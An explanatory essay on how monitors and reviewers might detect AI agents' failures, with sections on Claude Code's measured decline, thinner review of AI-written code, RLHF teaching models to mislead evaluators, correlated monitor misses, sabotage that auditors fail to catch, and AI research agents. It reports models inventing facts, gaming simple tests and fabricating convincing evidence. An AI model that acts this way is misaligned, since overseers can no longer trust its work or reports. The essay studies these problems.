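The most detailed outside evidence came from people who had kept their own records. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained publicly that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her saying her team had "data mined months of logs" to understand why. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* attributes the resulting analysis to her company, but Ben Vanik, a collaborator of Laurenzo's, posted the text online as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), with a note that Claude had produced it from his data.

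The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. Its most useful measurements concern how often the agent looked at code before changing it:

| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

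No single session could have shown this clearly. Agents sometimes have good reason to edit a file without reading it first, and Vanik's did so in about one edit in sixteen even when he was happy with them. A monitor that flagged every such edit would have raised 5,028 flags in sixteen days from one person's work. Counting these edits over time shows that they became more than five times as common.

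The figures have serious weaknesses, however. The percentages imply only about 1,160 edits in the good period and roughly 14,900 in the bad one. The number of reads per edit was also unstable from the start, falling from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the week after. Vanik also changed how he worked, from running one to three agents at a time on two parts of a project in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Agents may read less before editing when the tasks are different, even if the model is the same.

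Some of the counts don't fit together either. Vanik's report lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, although every prompt should lead to at least one request. The February logs are probably incomplete, so the 80-fold rise in requests that the report describes for March isn't credible. A script for catching phrases such as "should I continue?" supposedly fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the breakdown by type adds up to 149 and the breakdown by date to 176. Vanik wrote the script in response to the bad behaviour, so it may have caught nothing earlier only because he hadn't switched it on yet.

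The report's strongest remaining evidence is the timing of the decline. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week, before Vanik expanded his work and before the first change in Anthropic's post-mortem. The report mainly attributes the decline to a different change, which hid the model's reasoning from users in early March. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this affected only the display. But he named two other changes that would have affected how much the model reasoned. One, on 9 February, let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think, and the other lowered the default effort in early March.

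The February change, which the post-mortem leaves out, fits the fall in reading better than anything the post-mortem includes, but a match in dates doesn't prove that it was the cause. The vibecodehq blog post *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* quotes Laurenzo as saying that no combination of effort settings had cured the agent's preference for the easiest path. So Vanik's aggregate analysis, done from outside the company, probably detected a real change in behaviour that was invisible in single sessions. It didn't measure how many defects the change produced, and its main explanation was probably wrong.

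Reading sessions one at a time was better for finding a possible cause. When users sent Anthropic the identifiers of five bad sessions, Cherny read them all. The model had written no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, including the version number of a payment company's software and a list of packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that the model was choosing to think too little on certain turns, and suggested turning off its ability to choose how much to think.

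Cherny had an advantage over a monitor because users had already picked out the sessions that went wrong. Five bad sessions also can't show how often the model answers correctly without reasoning, which it may do routinely on easy turns. One user reported a huge improvement after switching the setting off, but the user who had supplied the sessions reported more poor results.

### When the harm is in the code

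Quality can also decline in a company's accumulated work, even if its agents are improving, because people accept more code than they can examine. The basic unit of this work is the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges it.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests. The average number per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI use probably doesn't explain all of the increase. The study's more cautious estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same months, is a 1.46-fold increase.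 The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

The obvious measures showed little sign of trouble. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though a footnote reports a drift from 91% to 85%. That drop is small relative to the merge rate, but it means the unmerged share grew from 9% to 15%. Some of the newest pull requests may still have been waiting to be merged when the data ended.

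Flat rates are good evidence against a sudden collapse, because engineers would have had to undo much more AI-written code if it had begun to break the product on a large scale. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository, though He and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

But a merge rate measures reviewers' decisions, and reviewing had changed. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If reviewers become more lenient, a company can keep merging at the same rate while the code gets worse.

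A revert depends on people too, because someone has to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo it. Suppose 4 in every 100 changes contain a serious fault, and engineers notice and revert half of those changes, so the revert rate is 2%. Later, 6 in 100 do, but busier engineers catch only a third. The revert rate is still 2%, but the faults left in the code have doubled from 2 to 4 per 100 changes. With three times as many changes, the company is adding about six times as many hidden faults each month.

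He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability, which is how easily developers can understand and change the code later. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers didn't have the company's records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Much of the AI-written code was also only a few months old when the study ended, and poor maintainability may cause no problems until someone has to change the code.

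Evidence on maintainability is mixed. He and colleagues cite earlier studies that link AI coding tools to growing complexity, code that developers soon have to rewrite, and more maintenance work for experienced staff. They also cite a controlled experiment, Borg and colleagues' *Echoes of AI* (2026), which did not find that code written with AI help was harder for other developers to extend later. That result is a reason not to assume that AI-written code is harder to maintain.

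The evidence on review from public code is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined, which suggests that reviewers paid less attention to each line.

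*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Faster merging could mean careless approval, or it could equally mean that agents get smaller and clearer tasks. None of these rates shows whether the reviewers understood what they approved.

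### Which condition failed

Anthropic doesn't mention a trajectory monitor in either post-mortem, so we can only judge what information one would have had. The table applies the three conditions for a flag to each case.

| Case | Mark in the record | Recognisable | Strong enough in one trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Worse answers | Hardly, without routing data | No |
| Stray foreign characters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
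| Faulty token picking | Odd or wrong words | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Lower reasoning effort | Less reasoning | Yes, if the monitor knows the setting | No |
| Lost reasoning | Repetition, forgotten decisions | Yes, if told to look | Sometimes |
| Limit on response length | Shorter text, slightly worse code | The limit, but not its effect | No |
| Less maintainable code | The code, but not its later cost | Only with knowledge of the whole codebase | Rarely |

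The stray characters met every condition. A Thai greeting in an English answer is easy to recognise, and one example is enough to justify a warning. A simple program could have caught it, but nobody had set up a check for such characters. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The lost reasoning is the hardest case to classify. A monitor with the complete log might have had the reasoning that the agent could no longer see, and might have flagged the agent for acting against its own plan. But agents also repeat themselves and change course for ordinary reasons, so a reviewer could easily have dismissed each flag as a lapse by the model. To find the bug, someone would have had to compare the flagged sessions and notice that all had been idle for more than an hour.

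## How can a misleading answer convince both the reader and the monitor?

An agent can also do harm without taking any forbidden action, by giving a wrong or slanted answer that looks competent. Unlike a slow decline in quality, a single answer like this can be serious enough to justify a flag, but it is hard to recognise.

### Where misleading answers come from

Suppose a clinic asks an agent whether text-message reminders have made patients more likely to keep their appointments. The agent has permission to read the attendance records. It analyses them and reports that the reminders work, although they made no difference.

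The agent may simply have made a mistake, such as counting cancelled appointments as kept, without any sign of doubt in its chain of thought.

The agent may also have reported selectively. Perhaps it compared patients with and without reminders by age, sex, type of appointment and so on, found a difference only among the over-60s, and built its summary around them. Every comparison could be correct. But if reminders have no effect and each of six independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The clinic's manager reads only the summary, but the monitor can see all six comparisons in the trajectory. A developer could tell the monitor to check whether the summary mentions the ones that showed no difference.

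Training can make both problems worse by teaching a model to write in ways people find convincing, such as stating conclusions firmly and leaving out doubts. All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, so a monitor that looks for signs of scheming may find none.

### How training can reward a convincing answer

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them, and developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will approve. The reward model then scores many new answers from the first model, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Correctness affects the score only as far as the raters and the reward model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

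Some simple algebra shows how this can go wrong. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that raters approve, and w the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then:

approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × w

If half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the approval rate is 60%. If training raises the share of correct answers to 60%, approval rises to 64%. If training instead leaves that share at half but makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises to 70%. Training would favour the more convincing model, even though it is no more accurate than before and its mistakes are harder to spot.

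Each extra percentage point of correctness raises approval by a − w points, which is 0.4 in this example. This difference is Youden's J, the measure of a scorer's accuracy used in the sample-size calculations, applied to human raters. If raters can't tell right from wrong at all, a equals w and correctness doesn't raise approval. On easy tasks, where raters catch most mistakes, RLHF mainly rewards correct answers. The risk is greatest on tasks that people can't check properly, which are often the ones they most want help with.

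### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In a reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

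For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One predicted how people would judge answers and arguments in this task, and the other predicted the general preferences of visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site. For the programming task, they gave a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

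RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely raised correctness. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
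| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two possible answers is worse than random guessing. The evaluators weren't making less effort, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% but failed the student's first test. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

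### Was the training realistic?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, is the most serious challenge to this study. They examined the code and found that training cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 each. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. In the formula, a and w were probably almost equal, so being right brought the model little extra reward.

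When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the resulting model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering and supplied the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

They blame the missing text entirely for the original result, but in one of their own runs, with the newer model and the text still missing, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or the way they prompted it probably mattered too. They also reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version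 of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the effect on that task.

In a reply included in the same version, Wen and colleagues argue that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that withholding the passage imitates supervisors who have no time to check long documents. The reply is partly convincing for companies that train models cheaply, but the original study had presented its training as standard practice and hadn't mentioned either limit.

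The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about how leading developers' models behave, but it weakens the finding about people less. The human evaluators had the full passages and still accepted many more wrong answers after the model's training. So a model that learns from a judge who can't check the facts may get better at misleading people who can, at least when they have only three minutes. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept the general risk, and note that it has already appeared in products that developers trained on users' feedback.

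### When the monitor makes the reader's mistake

A monitor offers a second opinion on an answer, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the reader. Suppose each of them misses 30% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, only 9% of wrong answers get past both. If they miss exactly the same answers, 30% do. For two checkers with the same miss rate p, the general formula is:

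share that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If the correlation r between the reader's misses and the monitor's is 0.5, 19.5% of wrong answers get past both, more than twice as many as if their misses were independent.

A misleading answer that convinces the reader is probably more likely to convince the monitor too. A monitor that can't consult the original source has to judge an answer by its plausibility, just as a hurried reader does. Developers train language models on human writing and human judgements, so the monitor may have learned to favour the same qualities that make the answer convincing to people. When a company uses its own model to monitor its own agents, as OpenAI does, the monitor and the agent may also have learned the same misconceptions from shared training data.

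An automatic check can follow human opinion more closely than it follows the truth. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues compared their reward, based on the two simplest tests, with the students' verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between different students. The students' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness. Wen and colleagues designed the reward to imitate people, so other monitors won't necessarily behave this way. But developers often judge an automatic scorer by how well it agrees with human reviewers, which could lead them to prefer a monitor that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers.

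In the reading task, one language model misjudged another. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the reward model's scores rose while the accuracy of the answers fell slightly. The reward model didn't have the passage, which any competent monitor should have. Fiedler's scorers were given a fairer test, but one of them did barely better than guessing on one model's answers.

A probe, a small classifier trained to read a model's internal activity, may not help either. An earlier probe was tested on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a cue. It detected the flawed code with a score of 99.3%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own RLHF-trained model, and it did little better than guessing. Other monitors that do well on staged misconduct may also fail when the misconduct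 isn't staged.

People can also miss sabotage when they are looking for it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with full research records and AI help could only weakly distinguish sabotaged from honest work, and did not do significantly better than chance.

### Checks that a good argument can't sway

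A monitor can do better than a human reader if it tests the answer. The programming benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, while evaluators in the pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 per program. Software that ran the full set would, by definition, have caught every wrong program that the students accepted, because the study counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests. When Wen and colleagues based the training reward on the full set, correctness improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

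Most work doesn't come with 34 tests, but a monitor with tools can create some of its own. For the clinic, it could recount the kept appointments from the attendance records. It would find the agent's mistake without judging how sensible the summary sounded. This takes more computation than reading the trajectory, and the monitor needs access to the clinic's data. It also helps only if the monitor doesn't misread the cancelled appointments the same way the agent did.

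Mathematics has a stricter check. People or models can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check every step, and a persuasive style has no effect on the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, requires Lean proofs in a benchmark of unsolved problems because other ways of verifying solutions accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones.

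### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and only some of the results had gone through this kind of check. The company grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

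The first errors emerged within a day of the manuscripts' release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the wrong sign, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit.

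The wrong sign was visible in the text and was enough to invalidate three manuscripts, but there was no reader who would recognise it. Someone who checked only one of the two dependent papers, and trusted the construction it borrowed, might have found no error in any step.

An author who handles difficult mathematical terms fluently rarely makes elementary mistakes with them, so fluent writing usually gives mathematicians some help in judging a proof. Language models can write fluently and still make such mistakes. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, helped run First Proof, a challenge that tests AI systems on research-level problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he says the answers were hard to check because they contained mistakes that nobody who understood the vocabulary would make. OpenAI, which entered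 the challenge, acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

Expert review of the 722 manuscripts has only begun. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae. One mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, while another thought citations of earlier work had improved in the papers he had seen.

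Three withdrawals out of 722 come to 0.4%, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody has checked most of the rest. The error rate also depends on how OpenAI selected the results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Suppose that a model truly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the others. Those 74 wrong proofs would make up about a fifth of its apparent solutions. The 300 and the 2% are invented, and the real figures could be much better. OpenAI published statistics on how many problems it had tried, and Sutherland wants it to release the unsolved problems as well.

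Even a Lean proof leaves something for people to check, because it guarantees only the statement written in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a separate solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and included a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But Lean hadn't checked the paper's argument, even though the Lean proof could have led readers to trust it.

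A valid proof can also establish less than its announcement claims. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics, and described this as part of another famous problem. A blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the problem's official description explicitly excludes. The dispute is over what the theorem means, so rerunning the code can't settle it. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the claim, though that should take much less work than checking the 1,147-page manuscript line by line.

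## How would a research group know that its judgement was getting worse?

A computer can check every step of a proof, but deciding whether the theorem was worth proving takes research taste, the judgement of which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing or believing. A researcher uses it when she drops an idea after one failed test, or suspects that a surprising result is a bug. If a research group delegates such decisions to AI agents, the agents may have poor taste, or the people may gradually lose their own judgement because they practise it less.

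### Why the verdict comes late

Suppose that in January a research group asks an agent which of two ideas to pursue. The agent runs a small test of each, recommends the first and gives its reasons. A monitor reviews the session that evening, but the record could look the same whether the recommendation was good or bad. The group then spends five months on the first idea and has few results. Even then, nobody can say that the agent chose badly, because nobody tried the second idea.

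The eventual verdict from peer reviewers is also unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. Each time, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (summarised in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

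Counting successes doesn't help much either, because research groups make few big choices. Suppose 40% of a group's projects used to turn out well and now only 30% do, a loss of a quarter of its good projects. Detecting that drop would take 353 projects from before it and 353 from after it, according to the formula used for the customer-service agent. A group that starts 20 projects a year would need almost 18 years of records from each period.

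### Two agents, six days and $3,000

Kirgis and colleagues found a way to get a more careful verdict much sooner. They gave an agent the main question of a research paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

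They tried it on two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for computing hardware, and web access. It could start other agents to help and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

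The agents did all the engineering that the research required. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and thought that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits a 2 and the one on table data a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

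From the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures:

| Failure | What the agents did | What a reader needs to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of the standard for publication | Relied on small, artificial or hand-picked data and presented weak negative results as findings | Knowledge of what the field accepts as evidence |
| Uncreative response to criticism | Narrowed their claims and added caveats | An idea of what a better experiment would be |
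| Failure to start again | Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards | The history of the project, and a sense of when to give up |
| Poor use of resources | Finished with more than half the model budget unspent | The budget and the deadline |
| Forgotten instructions | Exceeded the page limit and cut exploration short | The original instructions |

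To check that the failures didn't come from one model or piece of software, the researchers repeated the project on table data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Nearly all the failures recurred. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It found a real-world dataset to test its ideas on, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data.

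Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias alone probably doesn't explain the scores, because AI reviewers with no approach of their own to defend raised many of the same objections. The task may have made the results worse, since each agent had to submit a paper even if it had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace.

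The result may not last long either. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan further runs with newer models. They also list other experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, but those tasks have a fixed score, so somebody else has already decided what counts as success.

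### What an automated reader would need

The logs contained evidence of poor judgement. The agent working on personality traits planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on tabular data considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. A simple program could compare the time planned with the time used, the spending with the budget, and the paper's length with the limit.

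These comparisons would raise good questions, but an agent can have good reasons to stop early. If the first test shows that an idea can't work, a good researcher drops it right away. To distinguish this from giving up too soon, a monitor would have to judge whether the test was strong enough to rule out the idea. For example, a test on ten hand-picked sentences may fail because the idea is wrong, or because ten sentences are too few to show an effect.

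The agents' own reviewers could do part of this. Each agent could send its finished paper to another agent, which saw only the paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. Over fifteen rounds of revision, no reviewer recommended acceptance. The reviewers criticised the hand-picked personality traits, as the human expert did, and noted that the failure of six statistics can't show that no statistic would work.

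However, most of these reviews said "weak reject" where the experts rejected the papers outright. They listed the most serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Even the reviewers' correct rejections are weak evidence that they can judge research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times. If 5 of every 100 papers from a company's agents were good, that reviewer would be right 95% of the time and never find a good one. To test an AI reviewer's judgement, a company would have to include strong papers, without telling it which they are, and check that it ranks them above the weak ones.

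A more capable model doesn't necessarily read the logs well. After early trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the agents' full logs and asked it to improve the agents' instructions and software to keep the failures from recurring. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. The agents had made a similar mistake in their research.

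People who design a monitor may also look for the wrong faults. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Of the eleven whose answers were counted on this point, nine expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, and seven expected it to report its results selectively. Neither happened to any significant extent. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them, and Nguyen praised the second paper's honesty about its limitations. However, ten of the twelve collaborators correctly expected the shortcuts.

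A monitor that looks for misconduct would have found little in these logs. One agent put an access token, a kind of password, into its code repository. A security monitor should flag that, but the token had nothing to do with why the papers failed.

### When people stop doing the work

An agent with poor taste does limited damage if the people who receive its work can recognise a weak paper. Nguyen could tell which of the agent's ideas had appeared in earlier work, and confirmed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But the original authors had this knowledge because they had done the research themselves. If they had delegated the question from the start, they would have been less able to judge the answer.

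Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Most kept high-level decisions and matters of "taste" for themselves, but many said the boundary between their work and Claude's was moving. Between February and August, the share of internal Claude Code sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 9.9%. Some staff feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Others weren't worried, including one who admitted to losing engineering skills but expected that they could recover them if necessary.

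These answers show what the staff believed in 2025. The people who replied may have been unusually interested in AI, and they weren't anonymous to their employer. They were also describing much older models.

People might not notice their own decline. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers who used AI on code they knew well overestimated how much it sped them up. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites the same work as finding that AI slowed them down. Anthropic points out that the factors METR used to explain this, such as large codebases and unwritten knowledge, are also features of the tasks its own staff avoid delegating.

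In that trial, competent developers misjudged how AI affected their own work, even on something as easy to measure as time. A research group could make the same kind of mistake about its research taste, and the mistake would be much harder to correct because taste can't be timed. The trial is only weak evidence of how much time today's agents save.

### What happens to other skills

Shen and Tamkin's trial, from Anthropic, tested whether AI help makes people learn less. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All of them had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

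According to Anthropic's account of the trial, people with AI scored 50% on average and people without it scored 67%. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The people with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. They fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own.

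People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The quiz came straight after the tasks, though, and nobody has shown that it predicts what people can do a year later. It also measured how much they learned about something new, so it can't show that anyone lost a skill they already had.

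A study of doctors comes closer to that. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Each doctor had already carried out more than 2,000 of these examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

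The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they were exposed to AI and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Nobody assigned the doctors to AI exposure at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

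Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect, according to Scientific American.

As with the customer-service agent's extra failures, no single case could have revealed the decline, because doctors found no adenoma in more than 70% of patients even before the clinics introduced AI. The researchers could measure the change because the clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the AI off on some days. A research group whose members use AI every day has no AI-free days for comparison.

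*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) illustrates the same problem in people solving logic puzzles. When the AI was no longer available, those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the AI didn't necessarily cause the gap. But anyone who judged these people by their results with AI would have overestimated what they could do alone.

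This is only indirect evidence about research taste. A doctor looking for adenomas or a programmer looking for a bug knows what to look for, and somebody can usually confirm the finding soon afterwards, but a researcher choosing a question has neither advantage. Taste might decline more slowly than these skills because people still make most of the big decisions themselves, or it might decline just as fast without anyone being able to measure it.

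*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares randomised experiments and other studies and finds that AI's effect on what people can do without it ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive. The most plausible explanation is that the effect depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but none of the studies assigned that at random.

Shen and Tamkin's recordings fit this explanation. Four people who had the AI write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two people who had the AI write the code and then asked it to help them understand it averaged 86%. These groups are very small, and people chose how to work, so the better learners may simply have been more curious.

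Automated monitoring could help here, because the conversations would show which two people asked follow-up questions and which four didn't, while the finished code would hardly show this. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes, tutoring software already uses students' recorded steps to estimate what they are learning, though it is designed for that purpose. A company could count how often its researchers ask why a result holds, question a result or propose a test of their own. A long-term fall in these counts would be a reason to look closer, but it wouldn't prove that anyone's judgement was worse, since people also ask fewer questions about things they already understand.

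### Do researchers' ideas become more alike?

Delegation could also narrow the range of questions that a group considers. Suppose ten researchers each used to think of three project ideas, all different, for a total of thirty. Now each asks the same model for suggestions and chooses four from the same list of ten. Each researcher considers more ideas than before, but the group's total has fallen from thirty to at most ten. A monitor that reads the sessions one at a time would miss this because each conversation would look helpful.

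However, some evidence shows that people can use AI to explore more widely. In Anthropic's survey, staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done, though much of this extra work was things like documentation, testing and small tools. One researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem.

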